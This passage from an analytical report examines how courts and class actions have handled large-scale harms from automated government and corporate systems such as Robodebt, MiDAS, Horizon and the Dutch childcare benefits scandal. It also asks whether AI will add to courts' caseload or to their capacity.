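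The plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that a system called PxDx let the insurer's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification and gives Cigna until 23 December to respond.

The case against SafeRent is the only one of the four to have finished. The company sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, lost a flat because of her score, even though she had a government voucher that would have paid much of the rent. She and others claimed that the score ignored vouchers but counted debts unrelated to rent, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2023 the judge let the housing-discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed, although landlords had chosen the tenants.

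SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for voucher holders under its screening model for affordable housing, unless an outside expert had validated a new score. The money went to applicants in Massachusetts, but the product change applied nationwide, so it also protected people outside the class. Because the parties agreed on the class as part of the settlement, no judge had to decide whether the class would have survived a serious challenge.

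### Arbitration clauses

Many contracts require customers or employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), a restaurant showed that the expert analysis it needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while the most it could win was $38,549. The Court still enforced the clause. Anyone who needs an expert to examine an algorithm may also find that the expert would cost more than they could win.

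A lawsuit over medical payments shows how an arbitration clause can break up a class before it forms. Healthcare providers accuse several insurers of using the company Zelis to hold down payments to them. UnitedHealth (2026) states in its answer to the complaint that in March the court sent claims against it by three of the five named plaintiffs to arbitration. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2026), a joint planning document, the insurers' side argues that the claims of providers who have not yet appeared in the case should also go to arbitration, in whole or in part.

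Arbitration clauses do not bind everyone. People rarely sign one with a benefits agency, and a tenant or job applicant may have no contract with the developer of the software that scored her, which is another reason to sue the developer rather than the landlord or employer.

Lawyers have also used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. Most clauses make the company pay nearly all the fees, so lawyers sign up thousands of people and file all their claims at once, a tactic called mass arbitration. When 5,010 couriers filed against the delivery company DoorDash, it faced about $9.5 million in fees before any arbitrator had heard a case. It refused to pay and suggested a class settlement, but in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate as its contract required.

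Companies responded with batching, in which arbitrators hear a few claims at a time while the others wait. Verizon's contract allowed ten at a time. In 2022, a federal judge in California calculated that resolving 2,712 customers' claims this way would take about 156 years, and refused to enforce the clause. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected rules that would have let a few early decisions bind ticket buyers who had no chance to be heard. Milder forms of batching remain, and the large arbitration organisations now have special rules and fees for mass filings.

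Mass arbitration can get money to people whom an arbitration clause would otherwise have shut out. But it does little to fix the system behind the claims, because arbitrators decide in private and their awards bind only the parties.

### Relief for people who did not sue

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) made class actions more important in cases against the government. Before the decision, one claimant who proved a benefits algorithm unlawful might have persuaded a judge to bar the agency from using it on anyone. Now the agency could comply with a ruling by exempting only her, unless the judge sets the policy aside under administrative law or certifies a class.

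A court can certify a class quickly when the question is purely legal. *CASA* concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Lawyers filed a class action in New Hampshire on the day the Supreme Court ruled in *CASA*, and 13 days later the judge provisionally certified a class of the affected children and blocked the order for all of them. Nobody disputed what the order did or to whom it applied. A challenge to a coded rule that cuts every claimant's benefit in the same way is similar, provided that the agency admits how the rule works. The nH Predict case, by contrast, is slow largely because the two sides disagree about what the program does.

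Some critics object to certifying classes quickly. Justice Alito warned in *CASA* that judges who certify classes without applying Rule 23 strictly would, in effect, bring back nationwide injunctions.

Even after a class wins, its members may need to bring their own cases. Federal law bars lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the rules on immigration detention. In late 2025 a federal judge in California certified a nationwide class of detainees and declared the policy of refusing them bond unlawful, but she could not order the government to stop. Immigration judges kept refusing bond, so detainees still had to file individual habeas petitions.

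### Sampling and "trial by formula"

If individual questions block certification, a court could try a sample of the claims and apply the results to the rest. The plaintiffs in *Dukes* proposed this. Suppose a class has 10,000 members and a court tries 200 of their claims, chosen at random. It finds that 120 are valid and that the valid ones are worth $1,000 each on average. Every member then receives

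0.6 × $1,000 = $600.

The defendant pays a total of $6 million, which is roughly what it owes. But if the valid claims are all worth the average amount, 6,000 people get $400 too little and 4,000 get $600 they were not owed. The Supreme Court rejected the method as "Trial by Formula" and held that Walmart was entitled to defend each decision separately.

Five years later the Court accepted a different use of samples. Workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which the company had not recorded. Their expert timed 744 workers on video and applied the averages to more than 3,000 people. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court allowed this because each worker could have relied on the same evidence in an individual suit.

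A deployer that kept no record of why its software refused people is in Tyson's position, so the claimants could argue that a test of the software is the best evidence available to each of them. That argument would be weaker against a deployer with complete records, whose position is closer to Walmart's.

Salib thinks that both decisions depend on accuracy, and that the Court objects to statistics only when they give individuals the wrong answer. Under his proposal, a jury would still decide a sample of the claims. Engineers would then train a machine-learning model on the evidence in those claims, with the jury's verdicts as the correct answers, and the model would decide each remaining claim on that claim's evidence. If the model agreed with what a jury would have found in nine cases out of ten, 9,000 members would receive the right result, whereas under the formula almost everybody receives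 the wrong amount.

He points out that juries do not give reasons for their decisions, in reply to the worry that nobody could explain the model's. He also offers a weaker version in which the model's answer is only a presumption that either side can challenge. That version would probably favour defendants, because companies have lawyers ready to contest payments and most claimants do not appeal.

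Two practical problems are harder to solve. At two days per trial, 200 sample cases would occupy a courtroom for more than a year and a half, and 200 verdicts are few examples for a model to learn a complicated judgment from. A model trained on those verdicts would also be an automated decision system, so it would repeat any mistake it learned across the class. A court could hold back some verdicts to test the model, but a small test would tend to miss errors that affect only a few people.

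Some harms cannot be proved person by person. Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage whose chatbot should have recommended a high-profit product to 4,000 customers but recommended it to 5,000. An expert can show that the chatbot steered about 1,000 people wrongly, but nobody can identify them because its replies are partly random. Running the customers' details through an unbiased chatbot would not identify them either, because two equally good models may give the same person different recommendations. He suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 people and dividing them among all 5,000, so that each receives 20 per cent of a full award.

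This is trial by formula again, and American judges have mostly declined to adopt similar proposals for people exposed to toxic chemicals. The case for it is stronger here than in *Dukes*, because the managers in *Dukes* had made identifiable decisions. If a court cannot determine who was misled, refusing the formula lets the brokerage keep everything it gained from the 1,000 people it misled. A legislature could settle whether courts may use the formula by authorizing proportionate damages in a statute.

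### Group claims elsewhere

The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims hears appeals from one of the largest benefit systems in the United States, but for most of its history it allowed no class actions. In *Monk v. Shulkin* (2017), a higher court held that the veterans court had the power to hear them. In 2019 the veterans court certified its first class, made up of veterans who had waited more than 18 months for the Department of Veterans Affairs to prepare their appeals for the Board of Veterans' Appeals. It ordered the department to deal with those appeals within 120 days.

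Later rulings narrowed the power. Victor Skaar was one of the servicemen who cleaned up plutonium at Palomares in Spain after two US aircraft collided there in 1966. He challenged the department's method of estimating their radiation exposure, a single calculation that affected many claims. In 2022 the higher court held that the class could not include veterans who had yet to receive a decision from the Board. A veterans' class can therefore speed up or correct cases that have got that far, but generally leaves out veterans who gave up earlier.

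The European Union takes a different approach in its Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023. Only approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, may sue for a group. They can seek compensation as well as an order to stop a practice, and the losing side normally pays the winner's costs. Each country decides whether people have to opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in. The directive now covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, so an approved consumer group could sue a lender over an unlawful scoring system. It only protects consumers against traders, which leaves out most benefit claimants and job applicants.

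Opt-in class actions are much less useful because people have to know about the wrong before they can join. Australia's federal courts use opt-out class actions, which produced the Robodebt settlements.

English law has no general equivalent. An old rule lets one person represent others who have "the same interest", and Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to use it against Google. He claimed that the company had secretly tracked about 4 million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012, and he proposed a flat sum for each. His side had suggested £750, which would have totalled about £3 billion.

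In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected the claim. Lord Leggatt held that the law in question compensated people for damage or distress, so Lloyd had to show what Google did with each person's data and what that person suffered as a result. A uniform sum would have paid heavy internet users the same as people who hardly went online. He suggested another route, in which a representative asks the court only to declare that the defendant broke the law, and members of the group then bring their own claims for money. That would suit cases about an automated rule that treats everyone alike. But it is hard to fund, because a declaration produces no damages to repay whoever financed the case, and the second stage brings back thousands of small individual claims.

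In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal can hear opt-out claims for breaches of competition law, and a 2026 Law Commission project deals with consumer class actions. Consumer claims would cover a lender's scoring rule or a misleading chatbot, but not a benefits system. Complaints about a public authority's software would still depend on judicial review, and Sales says the court that handles it has no formal process for hearing such claims together.

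## How fast did courts stop known failures, and what did the victims get?

The table compares five episodes in which governments or public companies wronged large numbers of people using software. The Dutch episode has two columns because the famous court ruling concerned one system (SyRI) and most of the harm came from another. The "disputed use ended" row gives the date when the deployer stopped the treatment people complained about, which is not always when it switched the software off.

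| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | SyRI (Netherlands) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Horizon (UK) | SEVIS (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2015 | October 2013 | 2014 | 2013 | 1999 | March 2025 |
| Early warning | late 2014 | early 2015 | 2014 | 2017 | by 2004 | April 2025 |
| First suit against the system itself | February 2019 | April 2015 | March 2018 | individual appeals only | April 2016 | April 2025 |
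| First ruling against it | March 2017 (tribunal), November 2019 (court) | March 2016 | February 2020 | October 2019 | March 2019 | April 2025 |
| Disputed use ended | November 2019 | August 2015 | February 2020 | 2019–20 | about 2015 | late April 2025 |
| People affected | about 433,000 | at least 40,000 | unknown | about 40,000 parents | about 10,000 | about 4,700 |
| First payment | July 2020 | by 2017 | none | late 2019 | after December 2019 settlement | none |
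| Latest payment | due by end of 2026 | after 2022 settlement | none | continuing | continuing | none |
| Money paid or agreed | A$751m in refunds, A$587m in compensation | about $21m in refunds, $20m in compensation | none | at least €30,000 per parent | more than £1.7bn | none |

### Robodebt

Robodebt compared the earnings people on benefits reported to the welfare agency with the earnings employers reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave one total for a longer period, often a year. Unless the person supplied payslips, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the difference as an overpayment.

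Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no income while on the benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by

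0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

in each of 13 fortnights. It sends her a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but casual and seasonal workers are the people most likely to move on and off benefits. The agency also expected people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that the law did not allow debts calculated this way. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, revealed this advice in 2023.

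In March 2017 Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar who then sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and other members decided later cases the same way. Robodebt ran for another two and a half years. The tribunal's first level heard these cases in private, and its decisions did not bind later cases. The department could have appealed to a second level, which publishes its decisions, but it accepted its losses, changed the individual debts and kept sending out new ones. Carney told Fraser and Stardust that powerful opponents sometimes settle cases one at a time to hide a systemic problem, and that this was one reason effective litigation over Robodebt took so long.

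In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with Victoria Legal Aid's help. The government cancelled the debt before the court could rule. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. To defend these cases, the government finally had to ask its Solicitor-General whether averaging was lawful, and he advised in September 2019 that it was not. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November and conceded Amato's case a week later.

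Fraser and Stardust credit litigation with ending Robodebt after tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate inquiry had failed to stop it. The dates support this. Two individual test cases seem to have stopped the scheme, and the class action, which reached court only in the week the government backed down, then won money for the victims. Their other evidence comes from 20 interviewees they found through their own contacts, who can explain how lawyers choose and fund cases but are not a neutral panel on whether litigation works. Several still had doubts about it. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, thought litigation a poor way to fix a systemic error "because you can always settle". Vicki Sentas, who coordinates a police-powers clinic, thought its main benefit, a modest one, was exposing data about the harm.

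From July 2020 the government refunded A$751 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and cancelled about A$1 billion in uncollected debts. It already knew who had paid, so most people did not need to claim. Compensation for the distress took much longer. The first settlement, in 2020, provided A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

After the royal commission revealed what officials had known, lawyers reopened the case. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved a further A$475 million in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants, or about A$3,800 each. Those claimants were less than a third of the people who had received unlawful debts, so the compensation, which required registration, reached far fewer people than the automatic refunds.

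Robodebt victims are due to be paid before the end of 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. Parliament first had to legislate so that the welfare system would not count the compensation as income and cut people's benefits. The bill passed in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The lawsuit's funder has appealed the judge's decision to halve its A$71 million commission, Caulfield (2026) reports for the legal news service Lawyerly.

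### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The software checked for mismatches between claimants' reports and employers' records, and it too spread quarterly earnings evenly across weeks. When it flagged possible fraud, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply in time, it recorded a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

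Workers and their union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone that August, before any judge had ruled. Under a 2017 settlement, it agreed to keep people involved in fraud decisions and to review old cases. The state had by then re-examined about 22,000 of the software's findings and reversed 93 per cent. Unlike the success rates on appeal discussed earlier, this figure is close to a real error rate, because reviewers also examined cases that nobody had contested.

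The agency refunded about $21 million, but refunds do not compensate people for going bankrupt. Grant Bauserman, from whom the agency had demanded nearly $20,000, filed a class action for damages in September 2015. The state argued that he had sued too late and that nobody could claim damages from it for breaching the state constitution. Michigan's highest court rejected the first argument in 2019 and, by four votes to three, the second in 2022. The state then settled for $20 million. The lawsuit lasted seven years, and the judges spent most of that time deciding whether it could go ahead.

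Michigan kept the MiDAS software for other work, and in 2022 it hired Deloitte, which operates Tennessee's Medicaid system, to build a replacement.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials ran it in a few poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges found the law insufficiently transparent and verifiable, relying on the government's refusal to disclose how the system calculated risk. In England, a claimant might have lost for lack of evidence about how the model worked.

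The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. Nobody received any money, partly because the state did not tell people the system had flagged them. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. From 2013 the tax authority chose which parents to check using a risk model that treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. If officials then found a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, they often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The harsh treatment came from officials and how they read the law, not from the model.

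Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with the authority that the law required it to reclaim everything. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote that it had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them. The court reversed its position in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. The case counts against relying on courts, because the highest court upheld the error it should have corrected and so made it harder for lower courts to help.

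Palmen is now the minister in charge of the recovery operation. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and parents with larger losses can claim more. The government's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), records that officials have finished nearly all the initial assessments and are now working on the extra claims.

Parents can list their losses on a government website and expect an offer after about a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which calculates the damages but takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They may value being heard, or they may not trust the government to calculate the damages. SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would have to complete 675 a month for everyone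 to have an offer by the end of 2027. That implies roughly 10,000 outstanding claims, which would take until the middle of 2029 to complete at the present pace.

Meanwhile the queue has grown. The MP Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, cited a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before SGH starts work on a claim. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million and that some parents were claiming penalty payments for delays.

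Money also cannot repair some of the harm. Child protection services removed children from some of the affected families, and the government promised to review all those files. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for now. The programme interviewed a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care.

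### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999, had faults that made money appear to be missing when it was not. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to make up any cash shortfall. The Post Office demanded payment, ended contracts and prosecuted people for theft and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors.

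The courts contributed to the harm here. From 2000, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. By 2004, an IT expert had reported that a Lancashire subpostmistress's Horizon system was defective, and the Post Office settled its dispute with her confidentially. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself and lost in 2007, when the judge accepted Horizon's figures, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

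A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office in 2016. In 2019 a judge ruled that their contracts were unfair in important respects, and then that Horizon's bugs could and did cause shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but most of that went to lawyers and litigation funders, leaving the subpostmasters about £12 million, or some £21,000 each. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the compensation process that followed as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office more than its lawyers.

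Clearing people's names took even longer. From late 2020 the courts quashed convictions in groups or one at a time, reaching about 100 by early 2024. Parliament then passed an act that quashed hundreds more on a single day. The act left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had brought about 100 cases against subpostmasters with the Post Office's help. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of those cases are moving slowly.

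By October 2026 the schemes had settled 87 per cent of claims and paid more than £1.7 billion, and people have until summer 2027 to apply, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). The amount paid is about thirty times what the subpostmasters won in court. Lloyd also reports a new investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. A parliamentary committee had already urged ministers to clear the largest scheme by the end of 2026 and Fujitsu to make an interim payment at once, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Nobody ordered the Post Office to switch Horizon off, and it was still using a later version in 2025.

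### The student records

SEVIS is the US government's database for tracking whether foreign students are complying with their visas. In spring 2025 immigration officials ran about 1.3 million names through an FBI crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. Over a few weeks they terminated the SEVIS records of about 4,700 students, many of whom had only a dismissed charge or a traffic offence. A student without a valid record may have to stop working and studying, and risks deportation.

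Students filed more than 100 lawsuits within weeks. A federal judge in New Hampshire granted the first temporary order on 9 April, and by 25 April judges in more than 50 cases had ruled for students. That day, the government said it would restore the records, including those of students who had not sued. The disputed practice had lasted about a month.

This case moved unusually quickly for several reasons. Universities check SEVIS, so students learned of the terminations within days, and they could often turn to a university or an established group of immigration lawyers. The harm was immediate, and judges can issue a temporary order within days if waiting would cause damage that money cannot repair. The legal question was simple, since regulations list the grounds for terminating a record and the government struggled to say which one it had used. Restoring a record also cost almost nothing.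 A benefits agency that has underpaid people for years has none of these reasons to give in.

Most court orders protected only the students who had sued, and the government chose to restore everyone else's records. It then issued a new policy with broader grounds for termination, which a California judge blocked nationwide in May. A month later, the Supreme Court restricted nationwide orders in *Trump v. CASA*, so students would now probably need a class action to get the same protection. The students whose records were terminated received no compensation, and some had already left the country.

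### Most of the delay came before the lawsuit

Robodebt ran for about four years before a case challenged income averaging itself, and the government gave up nine months later. MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for a year and a half before the federal suit and stopped four months after it. SyRI operated for four years before the suit and two more while it was under way. Horizon had been in use for 17 years when the 555 subpostmasters sued, and they had their main rulings within four years.

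The judges were slow in some of these cases, but in all except the Dutch one, the wait for a suitable lawsuit was longer than the wait for a ruling. Faster courts would have shortened Robodebt by some months. An earlier test case, or a rule requiring the department to publish its tribunal losses, might have shortened it by years. The Dutch parents went to court early, but the judges were wrong.

Compensating victims took longer than stopping the harm. Australians will receive their final payments about seven years after Robodebt ended. In the Netherlands, the recovery operation has already lasted about as long as the scandal and may last longer.

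### What a court can order

Courts have several ways of dealing with an unlawful system, and they differ in how much they change it.

The simplest remedy is to quash a decision or declare a rule unlawful, as the Hague court did with SyRI. This removes the rule's legal force but does not by itself repay anyone. A judge may also send a decision back for the agency to make again. Since 2022 English judges have been able to delay a quashing order or limit its effect to the future, and American judges sometimes leave a faulty rule in place while the agency corrects it. Wrong decisions may continue in the meantime.

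Courts can grant a temporary injunction within days, as they did for the students. Victims usually need a separate claim to get money, and the Bauserman case shows that they may first have to establish that they can sue the government for it.

Judges can go further and order an agency to test or rebuild its software under supervision. The best example is the Idaho case on disability care budgets, which the plaintiffs first brought in 2012. After the court's ruling, the state promised a new formula in a 2017 settlement. In March 2025 the court found the state's health department in contempt and appointed a special master, an outside official who oversees compliance for the judge. Pi, Lichner and colleagues report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) that the settlement was still incomplete in 2026.

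After courts barred Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm, the state introduced a different tool in 2019. The plaintiffs kept litigating, and a 2023 settlement gave them damages and a right to detailed explanations of future cuts. The state had paid back some people earlier but had resisted an audit of the algorithm.

In these examples, agencies obeyed orders to stop something fairly quickly. Australia, the Netherlands and the US immigration service all stopped within weeks of losing or conceding. Agencies were much slower when they had to build something better. A judge can easily verify that an agency has stopped, but a new formula takes years of data collection and testing, and a state that misses a deadline can usually find a plausible excuse. Six or seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising.

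Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He argues that judicial review is sporadic, focuses on individual errors and leaves judges knowing less about an agency than its own managers do. He points to Social Security's disability programme, which decades of lawsuits and legislative reforms failed to make satisfactory, and expects more from internal rules on how staff design, test and use algorithms. His argument is strongest for cases like Idaho's. It fits Robodebt badly, because the department's lawyers gave the right advice and its managers ignored it. An internal check at the Board of Veterans' Appeals also made no measurable difference. Haim accepts that internal measures often fail, and he still sees some role for lawsuits that aim to reform an institution.

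### Forty-three challenges to AI systems

The five episodes are famous partly because they went so badly, so a wider set of cases is useful. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body over its use of AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", which returned 296 results, and added cases from two earlier academic studies and the news. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They excluded cases that consisted only of general criticism, and stopped adding others when they were no longer learning anything new. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and resolved these by discussion.

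Most of the organisations resisted. Some denied responsibility: Workday argued that it only supplied software to employers, and Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Others denied or played down the harm. When Arkansas cut care hours, officials pointed out that some people had received more, although nearly half had large cuts. Organisations also argued that the complaint belonged in a different forum, defended the algorithm as more objective than people, or withheld details as trade secrets, as Idaho and Houston did. Some conceded a little and delayed the rest. Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and continued the practice in the meantime.

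According to the paper's table of cases, the organisation withdrew or repaired the system in 21 of 43 cases, and the people affected received money or got back what they had lost in 7. Six cases ended with a symbolic response or none, and 16 were still ongoing in some respect. A case can appear in more than one of these groups. The 15 cases closest to this report's subject mainly concern bias and the allocation of things such as benefits, jobs or grades. The organisation dropped or changed the system in 11 of them, and the victims received a remedy in 4. Challengers therefore seem to be better at changing systems than at getting redress for people already harmed.

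The study's counts are rough. For example, it records the Houston algorithm as abandoned, although the settlement only restricted how the district could use the scores. It also counts McDonald's as having compensated workers for underpaid wages, but its own summary describes that litigation as ongoing.

The study better explains why some disputes ended quickly. In four cases, including the British government's use of an algorithm to set school-leaving grades in 2020, the organisation backed down in the same year. In each, the harm was obvious, everybody knew who had caused it, and there was an easy alternative, such as the teachers' own grades. The student records case meets all three conditions. The researchers argue that later in a dispute, the question becomes whether anyone can enforce the result.

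A sample like this cannot show how often challenges succeed. It contains only disputes that reached a database, a journal or a newspaper, and it leaves out people who never learned that a decision about them was automated. It may undercount failures, because people rarely write about complaints that went nowhere, or overcount them, because reporters favour scandals and may ignore a company that quietly fixes a fault. The 43 disputes also include a campaign against a data centre and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which have little in common with a wrongful benefit decision. Of the five episodes above, only the Dutch childcare scandal is in the sample.

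### Do payouts discourage the next failure?

Defenders of litigation reply that even a late settlement matters, because other organisations see how much it cost and behave better. Michael Rivette, a barrister interviewed by Fraser and Stardust, said that judgments set new "boundaries" in how companies think about risk. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, said that once a court has ruled, people in the same position can ask for the same treatment, and a sensible opponent will agree without contesting the claim.

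Santow's argument depends on courts issuing judgments, but most large cases settle. Fraser and Stardust note that the Robodebt settlement created no binding law. The government had also conceded the earlier test case, so no judge had to decide a contested claim about averaging. The Post Office case produced two long judgments, which probably helped other subpostmasters more than the £57.75 million settlement did.

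The size of a payout also matters less than the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a government cared only about money. If nobody had successfully challenged Robodebt, it would have kept the A$751 million it collected. As things turned out, it returned that money and agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation. If *p* is the chance of a successful challenge, the expected result in millions is

(1 − *p*) × 751 − *p* × 587,

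which is positive whenever *p* is below about 56 per cent. If officials had put the chance at one in ten, the scheme would have looked worth about A$617 million, even with the largest class action settlement in Australian history taken into account. This leaves out legal and administrative costs and the political damage. SBS News puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include about A$1 billion in cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect in the first place.

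Real officials do not make this calculation, and it might deter them even less if they did. Taxpayers pay the compensation years later, when the people who designed the system have usually moved on. A private company is more exposed because it pays from its own accounts, but only if somebody can collect the money. European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that they have no jurisdiction over it (Pi and colleagues).

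There is, however, some evidence that the threat of liability and bad publicity can work without a judgment. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, restricted teenagers' access before any of the families suing it had won. The fall of the Dutch government in 2021 must also have made an impression on other ministers, though a parliamentary inquiry brought it about. To test whether payouts deter agencies, researchers would need to compare how agencies buy or test software before and after a large settlement, and nobody seems to have done this. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system for penalising jobseekers, has also led to unlawful decisions, but it began in 2018, before the government had paid anyone for Robodebt, so it is not a fair test of whether those payouts deterred anything.

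## Will AI add to the courts' capacity or to their caseload?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could add to both the courts' caseload and their capacity. People who cannot afford a lawyer can now have a chatbot draft a complaint or an appeal in minutes, while judges and their staff can use similar software to sort, summarise and draft documents. Most people wronged by an automated system never challenge it, so a rise in appeals could be good, but only if courts have time to decide them.

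### Why a flood of cases might shrink people's rights

In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel expects AI to bring the courts a flood of new cases. Arbel starts from an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. This is partly because lawyers are expensive, charging $292 an hour on average. But people also have to see that somebody has wronged them, work out who, and realise that they can make a claim. Sociologists call these steps naming, blaming and claiming, and believe that most people drop out during them. Arbel asked ChatGPT what to do about a landlord who wanted the tenant to pay for removing mould. Its generic answer, that mould is usually the landlord's responsibility, was enough to take a tenant through all three steps. A chatbot could do the same for someone who gets a letter saying she owes a benefits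 agency $5,850.

Arbel worries about how courts will respond. Judges have limited time, and when cases have surged, courts and legislatures have often made it harder to sue by adjusting rules he calls "legal thermostats". After prisoners' lawsuits rose sharply in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to exhaust the prison's own complaints process before suing. In 2007 and 2009 the Supreme Court began requiring plaintiffs to show at the outset that their claims were plausible, largely to avoid the cost of exchanging evidence in weak cases. Later research found that this had little effect on filings except among people without lawyers. In 2013 the Court made it harder to prove that an employer had retaliated against a worker, partly because an easier test might encourage frivolous claims. People who reach a court for the first time with a chatbot's help may therefore find that the court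 has narrowed their rights.

He also thinks these filters will stop working. A demanding standard for complaints deters people with weak cases because a good complaint takes work to write, and AI can do that work for them. Courts might then tighten the standard again, which would hurt people with good cases but poor evidence.

Arbel concludes that courts should adopt AI themselves, mainly for summarising documents and answering questions about them, and he rejects most of the alternatives. A ban on AI drafting would take help away from the people who need it most, and a duty to disclose it would give judges no information once everybody uses it. More money would be the most direct answer, but even adding the whole US legal aid budget of about $2.7 billion would increase the federal courts' $9.4 billion budget by less than a third.

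Arbel's examples show that courts sometimes respond to a surge in claims by restricting them, but not that they always do. Congress dealt with the backlog of Medicare appeals by paying for more judges, although that took a lawsuit and several years. Arbel wrote that readers should consider his forecast disproved if AI had no discernible effect on litigation within five to eight years.

### What researchers have counted

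The number of cases is already rising in US federal courts. For almost twenty years, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11 per cent of civil cases there, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and plaintiffs without lawyers account for almost all of the increase. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so there is no clear sign that people are replacing their lawyers with chatbots.

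In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was nearly flat until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then grew by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year.

These cases also involve more filings and orders. Shah and Levy counted entries on the docket, the court's list of everything filed or ordered in a case. In cases without a lawyer, the average number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose by 23 per cent in cases with lawyers. The courts still finished the cases about as quickly as before.

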